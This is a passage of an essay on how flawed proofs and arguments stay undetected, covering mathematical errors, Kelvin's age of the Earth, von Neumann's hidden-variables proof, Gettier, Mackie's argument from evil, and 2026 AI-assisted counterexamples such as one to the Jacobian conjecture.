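Trust in the author also mattered. Bernstein quotes Voevodsky's own 2014 diagnosis that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Even readers who notice a problem may hesitate to call it an error. *Some instructive mathematical errors* describes how Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor at *Acta Mathematica*, questioned parts of a prize-winning paper by Henri Poincaré in the late 1880s. Phragmén wrote that he would have called one passage a great mistake at once "if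 the author were not what he is". The passage was a great mistake, and the journal had to recall the printed copies.

The resemblance to correct arguments may be the more interesting part of Voevodsky's diagnosis, because it applies to nearly every case described here. A rational number that is a square at every prime is a square, and the same holds for cubes and fourth powers, so a reader would hardly expect eighth powers to be different. Gödel's method does work without identity. An ordinary convergent power series does determine its function, and every student meets those series first. Readers tend to approve a familiar kind of step from memory, and these authors presumably made their mistakes in the same way.

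Some passages had few readers. In 1994 David Mumford asked his colleague Barry Mazur whether he knew of any false theorems that others had built on, and passed on the reply in *False theorems in print?* (Mumford, 1994). Mazur thought that errors often occur in turgid passages, which people skip for the same reason that they contain errors. His example was a paper by Ugo Morin, who claimed that every smooth cubic fourfold, a kind of geometric shape, has a simple description by fractions of polynomials. Mazur and Joe Harris realised at once that the paper must be wrong, and a student of Harris's found the error. Gino Fano had often quoted the same paper, but as far as Mazur and Harris could tell, his own article was entirely correct because he used only the sound part.

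Mazur took some comfort from this, since an error that nobody reads does little harm. But citations are then weak evidence that anyone has checked a proof. In *Some instructive mathematical errors*, Richard Brent admits that one of his own papers contained significant errors that went unnoticed for 21 years, although other papers cited it several times.

Closer reading does not always catch errors either. Brent describes a false formula about prime numbers that Vassilev-Missana published in a refereed journal in 2016. Calculating both sides in a simple case reveals the error, since one comes to about 1.216 and the other to about 1.223. Léo Agélas worked through the argument in enough detail to reproduce it, extended it, and used it in an attempted proof of a famous conjecture, all without noticing that it failed.

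A second proof can also make readers less careful, because each proof makes checking the other seem less urgent. Whaples's proof must have reassured people about Grunwald's theorem, though Whaples already believed the theorem when he set out to prove it. Yeung complains that two independent proofs of Dulac's theorem blocked nearly all further work on it, so partial results got less attention than they deserved.

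We should be careful with all these explanations, because people worked them out after the flaws were known. Many sound proofs also have true conclusions, trusted authors, familiar-looking steps and passages that hardly anyone reads. Nobody seems to have checked whether these features are more common in flawed proofs than in sound ones.

### How the cases were chosen

Every case in the table has an identifiable claim and at least approximate dates, and specialists generally agree that the argument fails. Most of the cases are also famous or have famous authors. These criteria exclude mistakes that a referee or colleague caught within months, mistakes in papers that nobody read again, and mistakes that nobody has found yet. The survival times are therefore examples of what can happen and can't be used to estimate an average.

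Famous cases also tend to be old. Bernstein objects that the best-known public list of failed proofs concentrates on older examples, which may suggest that the problem has disappeared. The entries for Baker and Rogaway show that it has not. Rogaway's failed proof also had practical consequences, because his encryption method was an international standard.

It is harder to say whether such collections contain too many false conclusions or too few. The blog post *Major screwups in mathematics* (The Universe of Discourse, 2008) asks for a false statement that mathematicians accepted for at least two years because of a published but faulty proof. Its author could not think of any, although readers later suggested some, and Grunwald's theorem clearly qualifies. One of Mumford's correspondents suspected that people forget false proofs of false theorems. Mazur replied that mathematicians would surely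 remember the collapse of a whole theory built on one, but admitted that they remember hardly anything, true or false.

The table probably overrepresents false conclusions. They make up six of its nine cases, partly because a counterexample is easy to recognise, date and publish. When an author quietly repairs a gap in a later paper, the theorem stands and there is no event to record.

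## Collecting arguments from science and philosophy

A calculation that starts from a false premise about the world gives a wrong answer even if every step is correct, so checking the steps will not reveal the problem. This makes some failures in science harder to find than failures in mathematics. They are often harder to date as well, because a conclusion may be found false long before anyone understands what was wrong with the argument for it. In philosophy, people can disagree for decades about whether an argument has failed.

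### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Earth had been solid for about 98 million years. Geologists now put its age at about 4.5 billion years.

Kelvin (William Thomson) started from the fact that rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, he supposed that the planet began as hot rock at a single temperature, that its surface cooled almost at once, and that the cooling then spread inwards by conduction. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to moving a roast turkey from the oven to a freezer. The outer centimetre cools in 5 minutes, but the outer two centimetres take 20, because the time grows with the square of the depth. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply from the skin inwards,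 so measuring that rise shows how long the turkey has been in the freezer.

For the Earth, the formula is:

t = T² / (πκG²)

Here t is the age and T is the starting temperature, measured from that of the surface. G is how fast the temperature rises with depth near the surface, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used these values:

- **T:** 7,000°F, a common estimate of the temperature of melting rock.
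- **G:** 1°F for every 50 feet, a rough average of measurements that ranged from 1°F per 110 feet to 1°F per 15 feet.
- **κ:** 400 square feet per year, based on measurements of rocks near Edinburgh.

Kelvin knew these values were uncertain. For example, a starting temperature of 10,000°F would give an age of about 200 million years. He also admitted that "we are very ignorant as to the effects of high temperatures" on how rock conducts and stores heat. He therefore concluded only that the Earth had solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago.

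A separate calculation seemed to confirm the result. Kelvin calculated that the sun could have shone for at most 100 million years on the energy released when gravity pulled its material together, which was the only plausible source known. *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) suggests that this agreement strengthened his confidence. But the two estimates were less independent than they looked, because both assumed there was no undiscovered source of energy.

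Almost all geologists thought Kelvin's figure was too low, but they could not say what was wrong with his reasoning. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay admitted to Kelvin that he could not understand the physicists' reasons for limiting geological time. Kelvin answered that Ramsay could understand them perfectly if he gave his mind to it. According to England and colleagues, nobody did so until 1895.

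### Perry's objection and the wrong culprit

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant to Kelvin, found the flaw in 1894. He failed to persuade Kelvin in private and published his objection in *Nature* the next year. Perry wrote that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's calculation, so he examined the assumptions.

Kelvin had assumed that the Earth was solid and had the same properties throughout. In his model, all the heat now reaching the surface comes from the outer 100 kilometres or so, and everything below is still at its original temperature. Perry pointed out that the interior might carry heat much better than the surface rock, especially if it was partly fluid and could circulate. The whole interior would then supply heat to the surface, and the cooled layer would stop thickening. American Scientist illustrates this by replacing the turkey with a bottle of hot cider,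 which keeps mixing, so the temperature difference across the glass stays large for a long time.

Perry worked out a simple case, in which a solid lid covers a perfectly mixed interior. The time the interior takes to lose nearly two-thirds of its heat is:

cooling time = RL / 3κ

R is the radius of the Earth and L is the thickness of the lid. For a lid 50 kilometres thick, this comes to about three billion years, and the heat flow measured today is consistent with any age up to about two billion years. Perry and the physicist Oliver Heaviside then tried a less perfectly conducting interior. If the interior carries heat about a hundred times better than the lid, the Earth can still be billions of years old.

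Kelvin thought he had good reason to reject a fluid interior, because the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the Earth were as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock might be rigid for a day and still flow over a thousand million years. He mentioned cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself liked to use to show that a substance could be both rigid and fluid. Kelvin would put a layer of it in a jar of water, with corks underneath and bullets on top, and within a year the corks would rise through the wax and the bullets would sink. He does not seem to have applied the comparison to the Earth. Part of his answer, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, concerns a correction to Perry's mathematics. In one example, the correction reduced Perry's age for the Earth only from 441 times Kelvin's estimate to somewhat over 100 times.

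Most people remember a different story, in which Kelvin went wrong because he missed radioactivity. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that radioactive material gives off heat. The following year, with Kelvin in the audience, Ernest Rutherford said that Kelvin had limited the age of the Earth *provided* that nobody discovered a new source of heat. Many scientists have since repeated the radioactivity story.

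England and colleagues checked this by adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model, and it made almost no difference. The Earth produces about 20 trillion watts of radioactive heat, or roughly 40 milliwatts per square metre of its surface, but this heat is spread throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring out heat only from the top 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle. Radioactivity therefore adds only a few milliwatts per square metre to the heat flow to be explained, which is between 40 and 80. By contrast, letting the interior circulate raises the possible age from tens of millions of years to billions.

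Kelvin falsely assumed that there was no unknown source of heat. This was the flaw in his argument about the sun, which runs on nuclear fusion, but not in his argument about the Earth. It is easy to misidentify the flaw in any argument with a false conclusion, because we tend to stop looking once we find a false premise, even though the argument might have failed just as badly with that premise corrected. England and colleagues corrected the premise, ran the argument again, and looked at whether the conclusion changed. This is a good check, and critics could use it more often.

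Perry's objection had little influence even though it was right and appeared in a prominent journal. Biologists welcomed his conclusion while admitting that they could not follow his argument. Many geologists thought that the Earth was too complicated for mathematical models. Perry revered Kelvin and did not press the point. Within a few years radioactive dating had raised estimates of the Earth's age to two billion years, so nobody needed Perry's argument to reject Kelvin's. England and colleagues think that the neglect of Perry's argument slowed progress in geology, because accepting that the Earth's interior circulates would have made it much easier to believe that continents move. This seems plausible, but we can't know how geologists would have reacted if they had understood Perry.

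### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales, usually predicts only how likely each result of a measurement is. A hidden variable would be a further fact about a particle that fixes the result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists thought ruled out hidden variables.

The proof relies on an assumption about averages, called additivity:

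Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

R and S are physical quantities, and Exp means the average result over many particles prepared in the same way. The averages obviously add if we can measure R and S together on each particle, because we can add the two results. But von Neumann also assumed this for quantities that nobody can measure together, and he applied it to every group of particles, including groups whose particles all have the same hidden variables.

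An electron's spin shows why this matters. In suitable units, measuring the spin in the x direction gives 1 or −1, and so does measuring it in the y direction, but we can't measure both at once. Measuring "x-spin plus y-spin" takes a third experiment, which measures the spin along the diagonal and always gives √2 or −√2. Suppose hidden variables fix all three results. For particles with the same hidden variables, each average is then just the fixed result, so additivity requires two numbers that are each 1 or −1 to add up to √2 or −√2. They can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so no such hidden variables can exist.

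But a hidden-variable theory only has to give the right averages over the whole group, so additivity doesn't have to hold for each particle. The following table shows this for particles prepared so that their x-spin is always 1.

| Quantity | Results for single particles | Average |
|---|---|---|
| x-spin | always 1 | 1 |
| y-spin | 1 or −1, equally often | 0 |
| x-spin plus y-spin, measured along the diagonal | 1.41 for about 85% of particles, −1.41 for the rest | 1 |

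The averages add up, since 1 + 0 = 1, even though the results never add up for any single particle. Each particle could carry three fixed results like these without contradicting anything we can measure.

### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher trained in mathematics, published the essential objection in 1935. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls" with additivity. The rule holds for particles that share the same wave function, the ordinary quantum description of their state, but this doesn't imply that it holds for smaller groups picked out by some further feature. Hermann called the proof circular because extending the rule to those groups assumes that no further feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was supposed to prove.

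*Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) says that physicists mostly ignored Hermann's work for many years, while the influence of von Neumann's book discouraged discussion of hidden variables for decades. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) makes the neglect look less mysterious. Hermann had sent an earlier version of her work to several leading physicists in 1933, and Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read it and took it seriously. Von Weizsäcker immediately conceded in his reply that the mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables.

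The 1935 version appeared in an obscure philosophical series. Hermann also wrote a four-page summary for a well-known science journal, but did not mention von Neumann in it. By then Heisenberg had convinced her that there were good physical reasons not to look for hidden variables, so her work would not have encouraged anyone to start. Her objection was nearly forgotten until the historian Max Jammer drew attention to it in 1974.

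In 1952, the physicist David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables that gave the same results as ordinary quantum mechanics. This counterexample should have overturned von Neumann's proof, as the number 16 overturned Grunwald's theorem. Bohm had studied the proof closely, and he wrote that von Neumann had implicitly considered only "an excessively narrow class" of hidden variables. Bohm later reported hearing that von Neumann agreed the theory was consistent.

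The physicist John Bell concluded from Bohm's papers that something must be wrong with the proof. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, called the proof's essential assumptions unreasonable. He did not know that Hermann had made the same objection 31 years earlier. In 1988 he told a magazine that the proof was "not merely false but *foolish*". Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, wondered whether the people who appealed to the proof had ever studied it.

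Bell also rescued part of the result. He assumed additivity only for quantities that we can measure together, and proved that hidden variables were still impossible for all but the simplest quantum systems. He then criticised his own proof because it assumed that the result of a measurement cannot depend on what else is being measured. This assumption is false in Bohm's theory, so the proof does not rule that theory out.

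### A dispute about what von Neumann meant

Some philosophers of physics think that Hermann and Bell misread the proof. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, points out that von Neumann knew that one can't always measure a sum by measuring its parts. His example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which has one part that depends on momentum and another that depends on position. Physicists measure this energy from the light that the atom gives off, not by measuring the two parts and adding them.

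According to Bub, von Neumann used additivity to define "R + S" for quantities R and S that nobody can measure together, as the quantity whose average equals the sum of their averages. A definition can't be a false assumption, so the real premise is that every physical quantity corresponds to an operator, the kind of mathematical object that represents it in quantum mechanics. On this reading, von Neumann proved that hidden-variable theories must break that correspondence, as Bohm's theory does. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle in a box is at rest, but measuring its momentum disturbs it and gives a nonzero value.

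Dieks agrees, and adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every hidden variable. Von Neumann wrote in his book that introducing them is impossible "without changing the present theory in essential respects". Dieks argues that Hermann ended up close to this position herself without noticing.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that von Neumann's other premises already define "R + S" as the quantity whose operator is the sum of the operators for R and S. Additivity is then a claim that may be false, and a hidden-variable theory can reject it for individual particles while leaving ordinary quantum mechanics intact. Von Neumann discussed giving up the link between quantities and operators, but he overlooked this much less drastic option. He also wrote that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for hidden variables to exist.

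Mermin and Schack seem to be right about the logic, because a second definition is enough to turn additivity back into an assumption. Bub and Dieks are probably right that von Neumann claimed less than many of his readers thought. Neither side disputes the mathematics or denies that theories like Bohm's are possible, so the popular argument that von Neumann proved hidden variables impossible is overturned whoever is right about von Neumann himself. That question is still open. *How can it be like that?* (2023) repeats the defence while acknowledging that most of the literature rejects it, and *Hidden Variables* (2024) also tries to rehabilitate his analysis.

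### Gettier's cases against a definition of knowledge

Philosophy's best-known refutation is Edmund Gettier's three-page 1963 paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* It attacks the definition of knowledge under which someone knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it is not knowledge, because he is right by luck.

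The case depends on two assumptions besides this verdict. The first is that we can have good reasons for believing something false, as Smith did about Jones. The second is that if we have good reasons for a belief and correctly deduce something from it, we also have good reasons for what we deduced. Both are hard to deny, though some philosophers have tried.

An obvious repair is to require that knowledge not depend on a false belief, and Michael Clark proposed something like this in the same year. This explains why Smith lacks knowledge, but it does not work for an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A man drives through an area full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. His belief that it is a barn does not obviously depend on a false one, but many philosophers say he does not know it is a barn.

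Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that such examples will keep appearing as long as a belief can be justified and still be false. To construct one, we start with a belief that is justified but false through bad luck, then add good luck that makes it true. This explains why so many repairs failed. We could avoid these examples by requiring a justification that guarantees truth, but then we would know far less than we normally think we do.

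### Whether anyone held the definition

In the usual story, philosophers accepted this definition from Plato until 1963. If so, it stood for more than 2,300 years, far longer than any of the mathematical cases.

The story is probably a legend. Gettier cited two recent philosophers, A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm, and said only that Plato seemed to consider something similar. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato's Socrates examines and rejects the idea that knowledge is true judgement with an account. Alvin Plantinga wrote in 1993 that it is hard to find explicit statements of the definition before Gettier, as if a critic had "created a tradition in the very act of destroying it". In *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* (2015), Julien Dutant argues that earlier philosophers generally thought knowledge required some mark that guaranteed truth. Smith's evidence had no such mark, so his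 case would not have troubled them.

Similar examples were already in print. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. Russell used the example to show that a true belief may not be knowledge, but he did not ask whether the man's belief was justified. If we date the definition from Ayer's version in 1956, it went unrefuted for only seven years.

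The evidence against the definition is also unusual because it consists of people's judgements about imaginary cases. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students of East Asian background often disagreed with the standard verdict on one such case. That would have been a serious problem, but later studies did not reproduce the result. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), Edouard Machery and colleagues found that most people they asked in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States denied that the characters had knowledge. This makes it unlikely that Gettier's verdict is peculiar to English-speaking philosophers, though it doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

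### Mackie's argument from evil

In *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that belief in God is self-contradictory. Believers say that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good, and that evil exists. To get a contradiction from these, Mackie added two premises:

- A good being always eliminates evil as far as it can.
- There are no limits to what an omnipotent being can do.

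If both are true, a good and omnipotent being would eliminate all evil, so none would exist.

One objection is that good beings sometimes have reasons to allow something bad. A parent may let a doctor give a child a painful injection, but only because the parent has no painless way to protect the child, and an omnipotent being presumably would. Mackie's critics therefore needed a good that even an omnipotent being could not have without allowing evil, and many of them proposed free will. Mackie had already replied that if a person can freely choose well on one occasion, the same should be possible on every occasion, so God could have created people who always freely choose well.

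Plantinga answered in a series of works, most fully in *The Nature of Necessity* and *God, Freedom, and Evil*, both from 1974. He imagined a corrupt mayor called Curley who would take a certain bribe if left free to decide. It is logically possible for Curley to refuse freely, but God can't bring that about, because making him refuse would take away his freedom. Perhaps everyone God could have created is like Curley, and would freely do wrong at least once whatever their circumstances. Plantinga called this condition transworld depravity. If everyone has it, even an omnipotent God can't bring about a world with free and morally good people but no wrongdoing.

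Plantinga claimed only that this was possible. Mackie said that God and evil were logically incompatible, so a single possible story in which both exist is enough to refute him. For the same reason, Plantinga could account for earthquakes and disease by suggesting that free spirits, such as fallen angels, might cause them, even though hardly anyone finds this likely.

### How far philosophers accept Plantinga's reply

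Many philosophers thought Plantinga had succeeded. William Rowe, an atheist, wrote in 1979 that no one had established that God and evil are inconsistent. William Alston said in 1991 that almost all sides acknowledged the logical argument was bankrupt. Mackie himself conceded in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that the problem of evil does not show the central doctrines of theism to be contradictory, but he still rejected Plantinga's version of the free-will reply. He asked why an omnipotent being would have to accept facts about what Curley would do, when Curley did not yet exist.

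Other objections have lasted too. Keith DeRose argued in 1991 that Plantinga had not shown that universal transworld depravity is possible, and that we shouldn't presume something is possible just because we can't see a contradiction in it. In 2009 Richard Otte found that, under Plantinga's original definition, it was not possible for everyone to have the condition. Plantinga accepted this and changed the definition. The flaw had gone unrepaired for 35 years in the most famous reply to Mackie, even though many experts had read that reply and the repair seems not to have changed its basic idea.

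Plantinga's reply also assumes that nobody can cause a person to make a free choice. Compatibilists reject this because they think a choice can be free even if earlier causes settle it. If they are right, God could have made Curley freely refuse the bribe. In the survey of 1,785 philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020 for the website PhilPapers, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Only 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that we have free will but that choices settled by earlier causes are not free.

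Many philosophers regard Mackie's argument as refuted, even though most of them reject something that the best-known refutation needs. This is partly because Mackie set himself a very hard task. To show that his argument fails, a critic only has to find reasonable doubt about one of his added premises, and Rowe claims no more than that in his remark. Showing that God and evil are compatible is harder, and far fewer philosophers agree that Plantinga did so. Some philosophers still defend arguments like Mackie's, including James Sterba in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019).

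### Why refutations in philosophy rarely settle the question

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1983 that philosophical theories are never refuted conclusively, then corrected this to "hardly ever". Usually, he thought, "the theory survives its refutation—at a price". He said that Gödel and Gettier may have managed a conclusive refutation. He probably had in mind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which ended the hope of proving all mathematics free of contradiction by elementary means.

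To keep a theory despite a counterexample, its defenders usually have to make some claim they would rather avoid. Someone who wants to keep the definition of knowledge as justified true belief can say that Smith did know who would get the job. This sounds wrong, but Brian Weatherson argued in *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003) that a simple and useful theory might be worth keeping even if it conflicts with a few of our judgements. Scientists do something similar when they trust a good theory over a stray measurement. Philosophers have no agreed way to decide when such a claim is too implausible to accept, so two of them can understand a counterexample equally well and still disagree about what follows from it.

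Lewis may have been wrong to make an exception for Gettier. In the 2020 survey, 57 years after Gettier's paper, about a quarter of respondents to the question on knowledge accepted or leaned towards the justified-true-belief analysis. Some of them may have meant a version with a stricter kind of justification, since the survey offered only short labels. Even so, this is a lot of support for philosophy's standard example of a refuted theory, whereas no comparable group of number theorists would support Grunwald's original theorem.

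Peter van Inwagen takes a similar view to Lewis. In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), he proposed that a philosophical argument succeeds if it could convert an ideal audience of neutral people while an equally able opponent argues against it. He doubted that any argument for a substantial philosophical conclusion could do this. In *Knockdown Arguments* (2014), Nathan Ballantyne notes that such claims fit badly with how philosophers write, since philosophers often present their conclusions as established and their reasons as decisive. He asks what a knockdown argument would have to be.

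If a knockdown argument must persuade everyone who understands it, a few stubborn people can prevent any argument from qualifying. If it only has to make disagreement unreasonable, philosophy might contain many, and continued disagreement would not show otherwise. But we would then have to decide who is being unreasonable, and people who disagree about the argument will usually disagree about that too.

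The survey may also make philosophy look less settled than it is. Bourget and Chalmers mostly asked about questions philosophers still dispute, and respondents answered questions outside their own specialities. Philosophers agree more about individual arguments than about big conclusions. In the survey, 67% leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism, but people on both sides accept that Mackie's original argument doesn't work as it stands.

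### Comparing the fields

| Argument or definition | Published | Main objection | Years between | Standing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin on the age of the Earth | 1862 | 1895, by Perry | 33 | Conclusion false |
| Von Neumann on hidden variables | 1932 | 1935, by Hermann | 3 | False as most readers understood it |
| Knowledge as justified true belief | 1956, in Ayer's version | 1963, by Gettier | 7 | Most philosophers reject it |
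| Mackie on God and evil | 1955 | 1974, by Plantinga | 19 | Argument widely rejected; conclusion disputed |

Kelvin's deduction was valid but relied on a false premise about the world, so people who only checked the mathematics were bound to approve it. The premise was not well hidden, since Kelvin said openly that nobody knew how hot rock behaves. He mistakenly treated this as a source of moderate error in his inputs, when it was a reason to doubt the whole model. Because the argument was about a physical object, later measurements could show that the conclusion was false even though few people understood why.

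Von Neumann's premise was mathematical, and he stated it openly and labeled it. It looked harmless because it is true of every state that ordinary quantum mechanics describes. Readers familiar with the theory had seen it hold many times, just as number theorists had with the pattern behind Grunwald's theorem. Hermann pointed out the problem three years after publication, and readers could then have confirmed it with a short calculation. Getting the objection noticed was much harder than finding the flaw, because it took another three decades to become widely known.

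It is difficult even to say how long the philosophical arguments lasted. Philosophers tend to publish objections quickly, and critics were answering Mackie within about a year. So the date of refutation depends on which objection we think succeeded, and experts disagree about that. We use 1974 for Mackie in the table because Plantinga's reply persuaded the most people, but someone who rejects that reply could reasonably choose another date or none. Gettier's objection has a clear date, but we can't say when philosophers adopted the definition he attacked, or whether most of them ever did.

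Arguments about AI risk can fail in any of these ways, since they combine premises about how future machines will behave with concepts that people mostly test against imagined cases. The philosophical examples also suggest that a weaker version of such an argument may survive when the original is refuted. After philosophers gave up trying to prove that God and evil are incompatible, many argued instead that evil makes God's existence *unlikely*. Rowe defended this claim in the same 1979 paper in which he dismissed the logical argument. Plantinga's story about Curley can't refute it, because a story can be possible but very improbable.

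## Finding out how hidden flaws come to light

People have found long-hidden flaws in at least six ways, and each works only for certain kinds of argument.

| How the flaw comes to light | Example | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the result and gets into difficulty | Kneser needed Dehn's lemma for his work on surfaces | Users need only a sound part, or quote the conclusion without its details |
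| Someone builds a counterexample | Wang broke Grunwald's theorem with the number 16 | The conclusion is true, and nobody tests the separate steps |
| A newcomer rereads the text | Yeung tried to make Ilyashenko's proof more accessible | The text is too long or difficult to attract readers |
| New evidence removes a premise | Radioactivity removed Kelvin's premise that there was no unknown source of heat | Nobody can measure what the premise describes |
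| Someone rewrites the proof for a computer to check | Researchers corrected error bounds in part of a quantum computing proof in 2026 | The argument uses terms that nobody has defined exactly |
| A computer searches where people did not | An AI model helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture in 2026 | Nobody can say exactly what would count as a counterexample |

Using a result is a weaker check than we might expect, because users meet a contradiction only if their own work touches a case where the result fails. Someone who applied Grunwald's theorem in degree three, for example, would have had no trouble. Even a direct contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong, and Voevodsky held the wrong side of one for fifteen years.

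Rereading a proof seems to expose flaws best when the reader has to explain it to somebody else. Ilyashenko found the gap in Dulac's proof while lecturing on it, and Yeung found one in Ilyashenko's own proof while preparing a clearer account of it. A familiar-looking step is harder to skip when an audience may ask about it.

New evidence can refute a conclusion without revealing the flaw in the argument. Radioactive dating showed that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low. Perry had already identified the faulty premise, but many scientists blamed a different one.

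Computers have recently made the biggest difference to the search for counterexamples. In 2026, AI models were central to disproving two conjectures that had stood for at least 80 years.

### A map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. We can undo the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. But we can't undo the map that sends (x, y) to (x², y), because (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both go to (9, 0).

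The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which a map scales areas or volumes near a point, and it is negative if the map also mirrors them. It is 1 everywhere for the reversible map above. For the other map it is 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0, where the map folds the plane.

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture is that it must. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) restates this more simply as the claim that if we can undo a polynomial map near every point, we can undo it as a whole.

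On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that refutes the conjecture. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes out its three components:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that two different points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then:

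f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) goes to the same place too, so the map has no inverse.

Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes more algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) did this almost immediately with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step. The paper also confirmed that the conjecture fails in every dimension above three, because we can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

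Alpöge works at the AI company Anthropic and found the map with its model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Outsiders could not at first tell how he and the model found it, which makes it harder to judge what the model contributed but does not affect whether the map works.

### Why nobody had found the map

Several mathematicians published incomplete proofs of the conjecture, including three by Beniamino Segre. A 1982 survey by Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright discussed some of the errors. Alpöge's map now shows that any claimed proof covering three dimensions contains a mistake.

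Sound partial results also gave people some reason for confidence in the conjecture. Mathematicians had proved it for all maps of degree at most two, and for two-dimensional maps of degree up to 100. Alpöge's map is three-dimensional and its components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so neither result covered it.

Trying maps blindly would not have worked, because a general map with components of those degrees has 239 coefficients and hardly any choice of them gives a constant determinant. Pissolato (2026) proves in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* that counterexamples are rare among all maps of given degrees. That is not very reassuring, because maps that meet Keller's condition are rare too.

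The geometry behind the map is old. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and for the curve behind Alpöge's map, three tangents pass through a typical point. A map that takes a tangent and a distance along it to the resulting point therefore sends three inputs to the same output. This map does not meet Keller's condition, because its determinant is zero wherever a tangent touches the curve, and the map folds there. Gao, following an explanation by David Speyer, shows how a further change of variables cancels the factor that makes the determinant zero and moves the folds to infinity, while three inputs still share an output.

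Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether someone could have found the map without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two simpler polynomials. Alpöge's f₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z) is such a product.

The simplest product worth trying is x + x²y, but a 1955 theorem rules it out in two dimensions. Van den Essen therefore tried x + x²y + x³z in three dimensions, assumed that the other two components are at most linear in z, and solved for their coefficients. He made the simplest choice at each stage and arrived at Alpöge's map, up to a change of scale.

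His reconstruction needs only elementary algebra, so a lack of theory did not prevent an earlier discovery. But he chose the form of the third component after seeing Alpöge's, and someone without that clue would not have known which of many simple choices to pursue. He admits he at first thought it too much to hope that x + x²y itself could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample, but it can.

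The two-dimensional conjecture was still open when Gao revised the paper in November 2026.

### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose we place n points on a flat sheet and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős noticed that we can do better by using a longer distance within the grid. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, which we reach by moving 1 and 8 steps or 4 and 7 steps along the two axes. This gives nearly 8n pairs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances equal to one.

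Other numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so larger grids can have more pairs per point. Erdős showed that the total grows like

n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n increases. He conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement of points. The best upper limit anyone has proved, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

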